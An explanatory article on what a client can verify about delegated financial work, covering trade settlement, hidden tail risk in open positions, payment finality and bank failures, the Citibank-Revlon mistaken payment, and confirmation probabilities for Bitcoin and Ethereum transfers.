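# Verifying Financial Work: Final Settlement and Hidden Tail Risk

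## What is there to check in a piece of financial work?

Financial work means moving money, trading assets and choosing which assets to hold, usually on behalf of somebody else. Whoever hands the work over, such as a client, an employer or a pension fund, needs a way to check afterwards whether the agent did it. Some jobs are much easier to check than others. A clerk with no training in finance can check that a payment arrived, but experts with full access to the books can disagree for years about whether an investment strategy is any good.

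Suppose a client gives an agent two instructions: pay a supplier $1 million, and invest $1 million well. Whether the agent paid is a yes-or-no question, which the client can answer a month later by finding the debit on the bank statement and asking the supplier whether the money arrived. The invoice may have been fake or the price too high, but the instruction was only to pay. The client can also see that the investment is now worth, say, $1,014,000, but even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether the agent invested well. A reckless agent could have reported the same gain, and a careful one could easily have reported a loss, because each result is one draw from a distribution of gains and losses that the same decision could have produced, and nobody can see that distribution.

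This matters for AI because an AI system that is weak at finance might hand financial work to a person or to another AI system, and people already hand such work to AI. In either case, the party delegating the work may understand it less well than the party doing it, and needs to know what it can check without expertise. Having the expertise does not remove the problem. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) describes a research system in which language-model agents build portfolios of commodity-related exchange-traded funds. Because the sample was short and there were several strategies to compare, the paper treats its statistical tests as directional evidence, not as proof of lasting outperformance. The researchers could calculate exactly how each strategy had performed in the sample, but that did not establish whether the better ones would stay better.

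### The stages of a trade

Most of what a client can check comes from records made as a trade goes through. *Recommendations for securities settlement systems* (2001), published by a committee of central banks (CPSS) and the international organisation of securities regulators (IOSCO), sets out the stages of a trade in an annex. Its three-day limit for settlement is out of date, but the stages are still relevant. Suppose the investing agent buys 10,000 shares at $100 each.

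A trade begins when a buyer and a seller agree to it, either on an exchange or directly between two firms. Each side records the trade in its own books, and the exchange also records it if the deal took place there. The buyer's entry is weak evidence on its own, because the person who entered it may be the person being checked.

Next, in trade confirmation, the two sides check that they agree on the security, price, amount, settlement date and each other's identity. An electronic trading system does this automatically. In over-the-counter markets, where firms deal with each other directly, each side sends the other its version of the terms. CPSS and IOSCO wanted direct market participants to finish this on the day of the trade. Each side ends up with the other's independent statement that the trade exists and what its terms are.

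Ordinary investors get a related document, called a confirmation, from their broker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule (SEC, 2011) requires it to give the security, its price, the number of shares and the date of the trade, and to state whether the broker acted as agent or as principal for its own account. The SEC's *Federal Register 30-Day Notice* (2026) gives staff estimates of about 30 seconds' work per confirmation and a cost of 40 cents for an electronic one or 85 cents on paper. The total is about $25 billion a year, for some 36 billion confirmations. The notice says the purposes include helping customers to catch errors and protecting them against fraud. How much protection they get depends on who sends the document, though. A broker's confirmation of its own dealing is not independent evidence about the broker in the way that a confirmation from the opposite side of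 a trade is independent evidence about the trader.

The next step is clearance, which works out who owes what. Some systems do this trade by trade. Others net the trades against each other, so a firm that buys 10,000 shares and sells 4,000 of the same share only has to receive 6,000. In some markets a central counterparty becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so the agent's firm no longer depends on the original seller. The clearing system then holds the list of obligations.

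At settlement, the shares and the money change hands. The shares now usually move by an entry in the books of a central securities depository, which holds a whole market's securities in electronic form. The money moves on the books of either the depository or a central or commercial bank. An entry may be provisional at first. Final settlement is the legally defined moment when the transfer becomes irrevocable and unconditional.

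Most investors have no account at the depository, so a custodian, usually a bank, holds their shares for them and records what they own. If the client gets that record directly from the custodian, it is a third-party record, meaning the agent has had no chance to edit it. The client can then reconcile it with the agent's report. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, the successor to the central-bank committee, defines reconciliation as verifying that the records of two different entities match. If the agent's report lists 10,000 shares and the custodian's record lists 6,000, something is wrong, and the client can see this without having an opinion about the shares.

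### Positions that stay open

A trade in ordinary shares is more or less finished at that point. The buyer has paid, the seller has delivered, and anyone can value the shares by multiplying 10,000 by today's price. With many other financial contracts, the first payment settles within days, but the most important obligation stays open for months or years.

A put option, for example, gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike. *Options*, from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, explains that the seller receives a premium and in exchange takes on the obligation to buy at that price. Say a share trades at $100 and an agent sells a put on it with a $90 strike for a $2 premium. The SEC would call this put out-of-the-money, because the strike is below the market price. If the share is at $95 when the option expires, the agent keeps the $2.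 If it is at $60, the agent has to pay $90 for something worth $60, and loses $28 after counting the premium. In either case, a client who looked at the ledger in the first week would have found a genuine, properly confirmed trade and $2 of income.

Until expiry the put is an open position, valued at its current market price. Revaluing it at that price is called marking to market. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, the economist Andrew Lo (2001) describes a hypothetical fund that starts with $10 million and sells 2,300 put contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American shares, on 20 December 1991. The index stood at 387.04, the strike was 360 and the price of the puts was $4.625. Four weeks later the index had risen and the same puts cost $1.125. Each contract covers 100 units of the index, so the profit was $805,000, or 8.1 percent in a month. The calculation is correct, but the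 puts had two more months to run, and a crash in February would have turned the profit into a loss.

Anyone can repeat the calculation for an exchange-traded option, because the option has a market price. If a private contract has no market price, its valuation may come from a model, and that model may belong to the trader.

Leverage can increase the owner's losses on such a position before it expires. Leverage is exposure larger than one's own capital, obtained by borrowing or through derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on the price of something else). In an SEC example, a share falls from $50 to $25. An investor who paid in full loses 50 percent, while one who bought on margin, borrowing half the price, loses 100 percent of their own money and also owes interest.

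Margin is the collateral a trader must post against possible losses. When an investor buys shares with a broker's loan, the investor's own stake must be at least 25 percent of the shares' value, and the SEC notes that many brokers ask for 30 to 40 percent. An investor who holds $16,000 of shares against an $8,000 loan has a stake of $8,000, or 50 percent, which is comfortably above the minimum. If the shares drop to $10,000, the stake falls to $2,000 while the minimum is $2,500, and the broker can issue a margin call, a demand for the missing $500. FINRA's *Know What Triggers a Margin Call* describes new rules that require the stake to be adequate throughout the day, not just at the close.

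Lo's fund ran into the same constraint in October 1992. The index fell by less than 3 percent that month and was still above the strike of the puts the fund had sold, so no holder could yet have exercised one at a profit. But the market price of the puts rose, which gave the fund a paper loss of $385,125 and raised its margin requirement from $8.3 million to $10.2 million. The fund had only about $8.1 million available, so it had to close the position and sell fewer puts. An open position can therefore force its owner to act long before anyone knows how the contract will end.

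The last of these terms is counterparty, the party on the other side of a contract. A counterparty can default at any time until the contract settles, and CPSS and IOSCO distinguish two kinds of loss that can result. In the earlier example, the buyer agreed to buy 10,000 shares at $100. If the seller goes bankrupt before settlement and the price has risen to $103, the buyer has to buy elsewhere and loses the $30,000 gain. If the buyer has already paid and the seller fails before delivering, the whole $1 million is at risk. Trade confirmation doesn't protect against either loss, because it establishes that the seller owes the shares but not that the seller will be able to deliver them.

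### A return and the distribution behind it

These records don't show whether the work was done well. People judge an investment by its results, and the basic measure is the return, which is the change in value divided by the starting value. An investment that grows from $1,000,000 to $1,014,000 has returned 1.4 percent.

The S&P 500 returned an average of 1.4 percent a month from 1992 to 1999, according to figures Lo reports. Even in those very good years for shares, the index lost money in 36 of the 96 months, and its monthly returns ranged from −8.9 to +14.0 percent. An agent who had sensibly bought the whole index would have had to report a loss in more than a third of those months, so one month's return is very weak evidence that a decision was good or bad.

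The standard deviation is the usual measure of this scatter. It describes how far returns typically are from their average. A fund whose returns alternate between +4 percent and −2 percent has an average return of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percent. The S&P 500's standard deviation over those eight years was 3.6 percent a month.

The Sharpe ratio puts the two together. William Sharpe, the economist whose name it carries, describes it in the list of his *Articles and Papers* as a "measure of return per unit of risk". Take the average return, subtract what a riskless investment would have paid, and divide by the standard deviation:

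$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{riskless rate}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the riskless rate is 0.4 percent a month, the alternating fund's monthly Sharpe ratio is (1 − 0.4) / 3 = 0.2. The usual conversion, multiplying by the square root of 12, gives an annual ratio of about 0.7. Lo's annual figure for the S&P 500 is 0.98.

This number comes from a sample. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) distinguishes between the Sharpe ratio an analyst calculates from the past n days of returns and the true ratio, which uses the strategy's true average return and true standard deviation. The analyst sees only the calculated ratio, which is roughly the true ratio plus noise, so when many strategies are compared, the one with the highest calculated ratio may not be the best.

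More data might help if noise were the only problem, but Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Avital Pilpel think there is a more basic one. *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution* (2004) compares three statements. Anyone can look up who the president of the United States is. Nobody can look up how the next coin toss will land, but the odds are known. There isn't even a sensible way to state the odds that a planet around the star Tau Ceti has advanced life. "The supplier has the money" is like the statement about the president. People tend to treat "this strategy is sound" like the statement about the coin, but Taleb and Pilpel argue that in finance it is usually closer to the one about Tau Ceti.

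They argue that the problem is circular. To work out a strategy's risks, one needs its probability distribution, which can't be observed and has to be inferred from past results. But how many past results are enough depends on the distribution. This does no harm with an ordinary die, because the result is always between 1 and 6 and a modest number of throws will show every possible result. But if the die also has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on 1,000,000, the true average rises by almost 1, from 3.5 to about 4.5, and somebody who watches a thousand throws will almost certainly see nothing unusual.

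In a portfolio, the rare outcome is more likely to be a loss. Suppose one fund earns 1 percent every month without fail, while another earns 1 percent in 99 months out of 100 and loses everything in the remaining one, so its true average return is slightly below zero. After a month, the two funds will most likely send out identical statements, and both will be true. The custodian will confirm the holdings and the bank will confirm the cash. The standard deviation calculated from the second fund's good months is zero, although its true standard deviation is about 10 percent a month.

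Taleb and Pilpel go further than this, and probably too far. They never submitted the essay to a journal, and its boldest claim is that no amount of information about a market's past behaviour would allow anyone to put a meaningful probability on a catastrophe. Even if that is right, a client can still learn a good deal about the size of a loss without knowing its probability. Someone who owns $1 million of shares, with no borrowing, cannot lose more than $1 million. The agent who sold the put at a strike of $90 loses $28 if the share ends at $60, however likely or unlikely that price is. But the client needs to see the contract to work this out, and a monthly return of 1.4 percent does not show that the contract exists.

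## When is a bank payment or securities trade final, and who can confirm it?

The supplier payment is the easier of the client's two instructions to check, but it goes through several stages, and at most of them somebody can still stop it or take it back. A debit on the client's bank statement doesn't show which stage the payment has reached.

Under Principle 8 of CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), the international standard for payment and settlement systems, a transfer is final once the sender can't take back the money or securities and no conditions remain. Settlement is also final when an obligation is discharged as the contract requires. The moment of finality depends on the system's rules and the law behind them, including insolvency law, so an engineer couldn't identify it by watching the computers. The operator will generally need a lawyer's opinion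 to know when a payment is final, especially if it crosses a border.

Principle 8 requires final settlement by the end of the value date, which is the day the payment is due, and preferably earlier. A system that settles the next morning and backdates its records doesn't comply, because a bank could fail overnight. Each system must also state when a participant can no longer withdraw an instruction. That point can come hours before settlement, so a sender may be unable to cancel a payment that the recipient hasn't yet received.

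### Gross and net settlement

Central banks usually run a real-time gross settlement system, or RTGS, for large payments. "Gross" means the system settles every payment separately. Suppose the client's $1 million goes through one. The client instructs its bank, which debits the client's account and sends the system a message with the amount and the name of the supplier's bank. The system checks that the message is genuine and that the client's bank has $1 million available in its own account at the central bank, as a balance or as credit for the day. If the money is there, the central bank debits that account and credits the supplier's bank in a single operation, and under the rules of a typical system the payment is final at that moment. The system then notifies both banks, and the supplier's bank credits the supplier. If the money isn't there, the system queues or rejects the instruction,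 and neither bank's balance changes.

The drawback of an RTGS system is that banks need a lot of ready money. If Bank A has to pay Bank B $100 million, B has to pay Bank C $90 million, and C has to pay A $80 million in one day, the system moves $270 million in total. A needs $100 million at the start unless C's payment arrives first.

A deferred net settlement system adds up the payments and moves only the differences, at the end of the day or at a few fixed times during it. A then owes $20 million, while B and C receive $10 million each. This is much cheaper, but none of the payments is final until the net amounts settle. If A fails before then and the system deletes all payments to and from A, only B's $90 million payment to C is left. B expected to receive $10 million but now has to find $90 million, so it may fail too. CPSS-IOSCO want systems to have rules that avoid unwinding payments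 like this, and suggest that systems for large payments settle in real time or in several batches a day.

Payers can sometimes get their money back from card payments and direct debits even after the banks have settled with each other. A cardholder whose goods never arrived can ask for a chargeback, commonly within about 120 days. Under Europe's core direct-debit scheme, a payer can claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, and within 13 months if they never authorised the debit. The settlement between the banks stays final because the refund is a new payment in the other direction, but a supplier who has already shipped the goods can still lose the money. A clerk checking whether the supplier has received the money therefore also needs to know what kind of payment it was.

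### What happens when a bank fails

Finality matters most when one of the banks becomes insolvent, but a system's own rules are not enough to guarantee it then. Several European countries used to have a zero-hour rule, under which a court's declaration of insolvency took effect from midnight at the start of that day. If a court declared a bank insolvent at 3 pm, a payment the bank had made at 10 am became void, even though everybody had treated it as final, and the liquidator could demand the money back.

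The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 overrides such rules for the payment and securities systems that member states designate. An order that enters one of these systems before the insolvency begins remains binding. But the European Commission's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on settlement finality* (2025), a proposal to replace the directive, reports that member states differ on exactly when an order becomes irrevocable and safe from insolvency proceedings. These differences cause the most trouble when a settlement runs through systems in more than one country.

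In the United States, wire transfers between banks come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Article 4A differs somewhat from the EU directive in that it mainly determines who has paid whom at each step. Once the supplier's bank accepts the payment order, the client has paid the supplier. After that, a cancellation generally requires that bank's agreement and must be based on certain grounds, such as a duplicate payment or the wrong recipient. Article 4A also gives legal effect to netting under a payment system's rules, which helps protect a net settlement from a failed bank's creditors.

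A payment can be final and still leave the payer with a loss. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies, when it was late afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York. Other banks had agreed to give Herstatt Deutsche Marks in exchange for dollars, and some had already paid the marks irrevocably through the German payment system. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York then stopped making dollar payments from Herstatt's account, leaving the banks that had paid with claims on an insolvent company. If one of them had checked that afternoon, it would have found that its marks had arrived, even though it had not received the dollars it was owed.

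Principle 12 of the 2012 standard addresses this gap: when a transaction has two linked obligations, one should become final only if the other does. For securities, this arrangement is called delivery-versus-payment. In the earlier purchase of 10,000 shares at $100, the settlement system typically sets aside the shares in the seller's account, checks that the buyer's $1 million is available, and then moves both or neither. If the seller goes bankrupt before then, the buyer keeps the $1 million. But if the price has risen to $103, the buyer still loses $30,000, because delivery-versus-payment doesn't cover the higher cost of buying the shares elsewhere.

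Payment-versus-payment does the same for two currencies. CLS Bank, the best-known example, has settled foreign-exchange trades this way since 2002. Such a system would have kept the marks from reaching Herstatt until the dollars were ready too. CLS covers only certain currencies and members, so some trades still settle in two separate steps.

Securities trades also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a misunderstanding between the two sides or a seller not obtaining the shares in time. The standard allows a modest number of these failures, and so does its Australian version, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2012). A client therefore can't assume a trade has settled just because the settlement date has passed. The custodian's record will show whether the shares arrived.

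### Who can look it up

The institution that keeps the accounts has the best evidence of settlement. For an RTGS payment this is the central bank, and for shares it is usually the central securities depository. CPSS-IOSCO want systems to tell their participants their final balances as quickly as possible and, where practical, the date and time of settlement. But the participants are mostly banks and brokers, so an ordinary client can't check the central bank's books and has to rely on its own bank to confirm the debit, the supplier to confirm receipt and a custodian to confirm any shares.

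The central bank can confirm that the supplier's bank received $1 million, but the supplier still faces a small risk because its money is a deposit at that bank, which could fail. This is why, under Principle 9, systems should settle in central bank money where they can and strictly control the risk if they use commercial bank money.

The client checks the payment by reconciliation. A clerk compares the instruction, which was to pay $1 million to a particular account on a particular day, with the bank's record of what left the client's account, to see whether the amount, date and account number match. A computer can do this for thousands of payments a day and pass the mismatches to a person.

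The check takes little effort, mostly because the law and the system's rules have already established whose record counts and when a transfer is final. The clerk only has to read the right record, without understanding the supplier's business or forecasting anything. The record has to come straight from the bank, since an agent who wants to hide something can forge a statement.

### Citibank's $894 million mistake

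Reconciliation shows where the money went, but not always who should have it. The clearest example is a payment Citibank made in August 2020. Most of what follows comes from *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), an opinion of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and had to pass Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August, Revlon wanted to pay them $7.8 million of interest. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, but divert the $894 million of principal to an internal account. This required setting three fields to the internal account, and the employee who entered the payment set only one. A colleague checked the entry and a senior manager approved it, and all three believed that one field was enough. Before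 the last click, the software showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave. Citibank then sent the lenders $894 million of its own money.

The next morning, reconciliation found the error that three people had missed. At about 9:00 the colleague who had checked the entry began the routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits, and by 9:37 he had emailed the manager that the principal seemed to have gone out. Reconciliation worked because Citibank had a record of where the money was meant to go and could compare it with where the money went. The evening before, the employee who had entered the payment had sent his colleague screenshots that listed the $894 million as paid. He noticed nothing wrong because he assumed the money had gone to the internal account.

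Citibank asked for the money back that afternoon. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers acting for the others refused to return roughly $500 million. They had a clear incentive to keep it. The loan wasn't due until 2023, and Revlon was in such trouble that the loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of its face value, but the payment had given each lender exactly what Revlon owed it.

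Nobody disputed which accounts the money had left or entered, so the court couldn't decide the case from the records. New York law normally requires people to return money they receive by mistake, but the discharge-for-value rule exempts some creditors who receive what a debtor owes them. According to the law firm Choate (2022), the trial court applied this rule on 16 February 2021 and let the managers keep the money. The judge found that the lenders were owed the exact sums they received, that nobody on their side had tricked Citibank into paying, and that they had no notice of the mistake when the money arrived.

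The appeal court vacated that judgment on 8 September 2022, holding that the managers did have notice of the mistake. The payments had surprised some of their staff or administrators before Citibank asked for the money back, and one had written "Could this be a mistake?", but none of the managers had called Citibank or Revlon to check. The court also held that the exception did not apply to a loan that wasn't yet due. Citibank had traced the payment in a morning, but by the time of the ruling more than two years had passed and Revlon had filed for bankruptcy.

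Finality limits how a sender can get its money back, but it doesn't give the recipient a right to keep it. The European Commission's proposal explicitly leaves people free to sue for restitution after a transfer, including in cases of fraud or technical error, as long as the claim doesn't revoke the transfer order inside the system or unwind its netting. A successful claimant receives a new payment, and the original one isn't reversed. For the client with the supplier, a matching debit is good evidence that the agent followed an instruction to pay $1 million. It is much weaker evidence if the instruction was to "pay whatever we owe", because somebody also has to check what is owed and when it is due.

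### Tokenised assets

All of this assumes that one institution keeps the authoritative record. That may be less clear for tokenised assets, which are shares, bonds or other assets that appear as digital tokens on a ledger, often one that many computers maintain together. IOSCO's *Tokenization of Financial Assets* (2025) warns that a token's operational transfer and its final settlement might not coincide, so a buyer could see the token arrive before the law treats the transfer as final.

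In one of IOSCO's examples, a buyer pays for a tokenised security through the ordinary banking system and receives the token. The ledger later splits into two competing versions (a fork), and the token transfer is lost. The buyer may be unable to recover the money. Herstatt's counterparties had much the same problem, because one half of an exchange was final and the other was not. The obvious remedy is delivery-versus-payment on the ledger, but that needs a reliable form of money there, and IOSCO found that the options were still in development. Market participants who had a choice seemed to prefer the traditional settlement systems.

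IOSCO also notes that most tokenised financial assets are in registered form. An official register determines who owns them, so holding the token does not by itself prove ownership. A client who can see the token in a digital wallet should still find out whether the token's ledger is the legal register or only a copy of it.

The European Commission's proposal would bring systems that run on distributed ledgers under the EU's finality rules. It was still a proposal when ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade association, welcomed it in April 2026. In June, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) still described a companion reform from the same package as a proposal, and reported that few firms had taken up the EU's existing pilot scheme for such systems. Under the draft, a designated distributed-ledger system would need "deterministic and legally enforceable finality moments". But the same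 article would let EU regulators draft standards for systems whose finality is only probabilistic, meaning that a reversal becomes increasingly unlikely but never impossible. It isn't obvious how a system could satisfy both descriptions, and the draft leaves the regulators to work that out.

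## How many confirmations make a blockchain transfer safe?

Bitcoin is the best-known system whose finality is only probabilistic. None of its rules makes a payment irrevocable, so the recipient has to decide how long to wait before relying on it. The advantage is that anyone can look up the payment. If the client pays the supplier $1 million in bitcoin, both can check the same public record without asking a bank.

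The design comes from *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Nakamoto. Thousands of computers keep copies of a list of transactions, divided into blocks. Participants called miners compete to add the next block, and about every ten minutes one of them succeeds and earns a reward.

### Checking that a payment is in a block

The check relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash (32 bytes in Bitcoin). The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

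Suppose a block holds four transactions, A, B, C and D. The miner hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together. The last hash, the Merkle root, goes into the block's 80-byte header. To check that D is in the block, the supplier needs only D, the hash of C and the combined hash of A and B. The supplier hashes D, hashes the result together with C's hash, and then hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B. If the final hash matches the root in the header, D is in the block.

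Each extra hash doubles the number of transactions a proof can handle, so a proof for a block of N transactions needs about log₂ N hashes. It needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, for 4,096 transactions and 20 for about a million. Nakamoto estimated that the block headers take up 4.2 megabytes a year.

Each header also contains the hash of the previous header, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. The Blockchain* shows. Changing an old payment would therefore change its block's root and header, and break the link to every later block. Repairing the links takes a lot of computation because of proof of work, which requires each header's hash to begin with a set number of zeros. Miners can find such a header only by trying enormous numbers of variations, but anyone can check the result by calculating one hash.

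A Merkle proof shows that a transaction is in a block, but not that the recipient still has the coins, according to Nakamoto Institute's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details*. Checking that requires processing all the later blocks. The record also shows addresses instead of names, so the client has to get the right address from the supplier, not from the agent who made the payment. The block may also be dropped from the chain later.

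### Why a newer chain can replace an older one

Two miners sometimes find a block at almost the same time, which temporarily creates two versions of the newest history. Bitcoin's software treats the chain with the most proof of work, usually the longest, as the valid one. When one version pulls ahead, everybody switches to it and drops the other's blocks, which is called a chain reorganisation. In March 2026, the mining pools AntPool and ViaBTC found one block each after a split, but a third pool, Foundry USA, overtook them and made both blocks worthless. U.Today's *Bitcoin Network Experiences Rare Two-Block Reorg, What Does It Mean?* describes this as an ordinary race, not an attack. Payments in discarded blocks normally go into a later block.

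A dishonest payer can deliberately cause a reorganisation to spend the same coins twice, which is called double spending. The payer sends the supplier $1 million and secretly starts mining another chain, which branches off from the block before the payment and sends the same coins back to the payer. After the supplier ships the goods, the payer publishes the secret chain as soon as it is longer than the public one. The network then switches to it, and the supplier's payment disappears. Attackers can only reverse their own recent payments, because taking other people's coins would require those people's digital signatures.

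The supplier can defend against this by waiting for block confirmations. A payment's confirmations are the number of blocks from the one that contains it to the newest, counting both. Each new block adds one to the number the attacker has to exceed.

### The probability of catching up

Section 11 of Nakamoto's paper calculates how much this helps. Let p be the probability that honest miners find the next block, and q = 1 − p the probability that the attacker does. These probabilities equal each side's share of the total computing power.

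Suppose the attacker is one block behind, and let r be the probability of ever drawing level. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and is level at once. With probability p, the honest miners find it, and the attacker then has to make up one block twice, which has probability r². So

$$r = q + p\,r^2$$

The solutions are r = 1 and r = q/p, and the second is the right one when the attacker has less than half of the power. An attacker who is z blocks behind has to make up one block z times, which gives

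$$q_z = \begin{cases} (q/p)^z & \text{if } q < p \\ 1 & \text{if } q \ge p \end{cases}$$

With 10 percent of the power, q/p is 1/9, so an attacker who is six blocks behind has about 1 chance in 531,000.

The supplier can't see how far behind the attacker is, though, because the other chain is secret. While the honest miners find z blocks, the attacker finds λ = zq/p on average. Nakamoto assumes that the honest blocks took exactly the average time, in which case the attacker's number of blocks, k, follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of random events. Weighting each possible k by the chance of catching up from there gives the probability P that the attack ever succeeds:

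$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{z} \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}\left(1 - \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{z-k}\right)$$

Here z is the number of blocks added after the block that contains the payment, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

The assumption about average time is slightly wrong. Honest miners are sometimes unlucky, and a slow hour for them is extra time for the attacker. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, replaces the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which counts how many blocks the attacker finds before the honest miners find their nth. For q < p the result is

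$$P = 1 - \sum_{m=0}^{n} \binom{m+n-1}{m}\left(p^n q^m - p^m q^n\right)$$

where n is the number of confirmations, m is the number of blocks the attacker has found, and the bracket after the summation sign is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n − 1. *The mathematics of Bitcoin* (2020) reports a proof that the negative binomial is the correct distribution here.

The case of one confirmation is easy to check by hand. An attacker with 10 percent of the mining power has a 90 percent chance of having found no blocks when the first honest block appears, and then a 1-in-9 chance of catching up, which multiply to 10 percent. The attacker also has a 10 percent chance of having already found a block by then, so the total chance of success is 20 percent.

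Rosenfeld's n counts the block containing the payment, which Nakamoto's z does not, but Rosenfeld also gives the attacker a one-block head start. With that head start, the two calculations differ only in the probability distribution they use, so the table compares them at z = n.

| Blocks (z or n) | 10% attacker, original | 10% attacker, corrected | 30% attacker, original | 30% attacker, corrected |
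|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.6% | 44.6% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| 6 | 0.024% | 0.059% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The correction more than doubles a 10 percent attacker's chance of success at six blocks, but the attacker's share of the computing power matters far more. Under Nakamoto's formula, keeping the risk below 0.1 percent takes 5 blocks against an attacker with 10 percent of the power, 24 against one with 30 percent and 340 against one with 45 percent. No number of blocks is enough against an attacker with half of the power or more.

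Many people wait for six confirmations, which takes about an hour. Rosenfeld calls the figure arbitrary. It suits someone who expects an attacker to have at most 10 percent of the mining power and accepts a risk of 0.1 percent. Both calculations also assume that honest miners hear about each new block immediately. In practice, delays make them waste some work on outdated blocks, which helps the attacker. *Double Spending Analysis of Nakamoto Consensus for Time-Varying Mining Rates* (2024) offers a way to include measured delays.

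These probabilities may overstate the risk to small payments, because a failed attacker loses the rewards for every block in the secret chain. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2019), in *On Profitability of Nakamoto double spend*, calculate that one or two confirmations are enough to make an attack unprofitable if the payment is of average size and the attacker's share is small. A supplier owed $1 million should wait longer. Perhaps a supplier owed much less should too, because a single secret chain can cancel payments to many merchants at once, as Rosenfeld notes.

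### Finality by voting

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, replaced miners with validators in 2022. Validators lock up a deposit, called a stake, in Ethereum's currency, ether. The method for making blocks final comes from *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017).

One validator can propose a block in each 12-second slot, and 32 slots make an epoch. The first block of each epoch is a checkpoint. Validators vote to link an earlier checkpoint to a newer one. If validators with at least two-thirds of the total stake vote for the link, the newer checkpoint is "justified". It becomes final when another two-thirds vote links it to the next checkpoint.

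Two rules make this hard to reverse. A validator must not vote for two different checkpoints at the same height, and must not cast one vote whose start and end points enclose those of another. Validators sign their votes, so anyone can prove a violation by producing both signatures. The protocol then destroys some or all of the offender's stake, a penalty called slashing.

If 60 of 90 validators with equal stakes vote for one checkpoint and 60 vote for a rival at the same height, at least 30 must have voted for both. Those 30 hold a third of the stake, and their signatures prove they broke the first rule. The second rule extends the argument to rivals at different heights. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which sets out the version Ethereum adopted, mentions that researchers have also verified the theorem with proof-checking software.

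Edgington, who coordinates work on faster finality at the Ethereum Foundation, puts a third of the stake at almost 13 million ether. Forfeiting that much is a strong deterrent, but a supplier who lost a payment would get none of the forfeited ether, because the protocol burns it.

By Edgington's figures, finality takes at least 768 seconds and averages 960 seconds (16 minutes), because a payment has to wait for the next checkpoint and then two rounds of voting. These timings still seem to be current. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported in late November that the next major upgrade had no date for the main network, and faster finality is not one of its headline changes. Edgington hopes to reduce finality to about 10 seconds eventually, with the first step possibly in 2027.

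A new fast confirmation rule lets a computer determine in about 13 seconds that a block is unlikely to be reversed. According to ForkLog, the rule assumes that validators' messages arrive within seconds and that nobody controls more than 25 percent of the stake. It has no slashing guarantee, so for $1 million the supplier might as well wait the quarter of an hour.

Validators with a third of the stake can also stop blocks from becoming final by withholding their votes. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page on Ethereum's official site, explains that after four epochs the protocol responds by draining those validators' stakes until the rest have two-thirds of the total again. A stall is much less dangerous to the supplier than a reversal, because the supplier can see that the payment isn't final and hold on to the goods.

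### When the attacker has a larger share

Ethereum Classic, a proof-of-work chain that split from Ethereum in 2016, had far fewer miners than Ethereum, and anyone could rent the same type of computing power online. In January 2019 the exchange Coinbase found 12 reorganisations of the chain that contained double spends. Some replaced more than 100 blocks, and the double spends totalled 219,500 of the chain's coins, or about $1.1 million.

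The attacks in August 2020 went much deeper. The first replaced 3,693 blocks, roughly half a day of history. The analysis firm Bitquery estimated that the attacker double-spent $5.6 million after renting about $192,000 worth of computing power. A second attack a few days later replaced more than 4,000 blocks and took about $1.7 million, and a third, at the end of the month, replaced more than 7,000. These attacks are consistent with the formula, which gives an attacker with most of the computing power a 100 percent chance of success. An exchange that waited for a few hundred confirmations had wrongly assumed that nobody could get a majority.

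An attacker doesn't always need a majority of the computing power. On 14 September 2025, a mining pool called Qubic released a hidden chain that replaced 18 blocks of the privacy-focused currency Monero and invalidated 117 or 118 transactions, ForkLog reported. Monero hides transaction amounts, so outsiders can't calculate the total value affected. BeInCrypto's *Monero Stability Questioned as Chain Suffers 18 Block Reorg* (2025) says Qubic had the largest share of the publicly visible computing power, but that share wasn't necessarily more than half. Monero normally makes recipients wait ten blocks before spending new coins. Against a miner with 40 percent of the computing power, Rosenfeld's table gives a 37 percent chance of reversing a payment with ten confirmations. That is the chance for a single attempt, and a pool that mines continuously can try repeatedly.

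Litecoin's reorganisation in April 2026 had a different cause. A software bug let an attacker create invalid coins, which miners with outdated software accepted. The attacker quickly swapped the coins for ether through other services. Miners with the corrected software rejected the blocks containing the invalid coins and built another chain, which took about three hours to overtake the faulty one and removed 13 blocks, according to Protos' *Litecoin had to eat its own insults about Solana’s downtime*. Honest miners caused this reorganisation by following different rules, whereas the catch-up formula assumes that they all follow the same ones.

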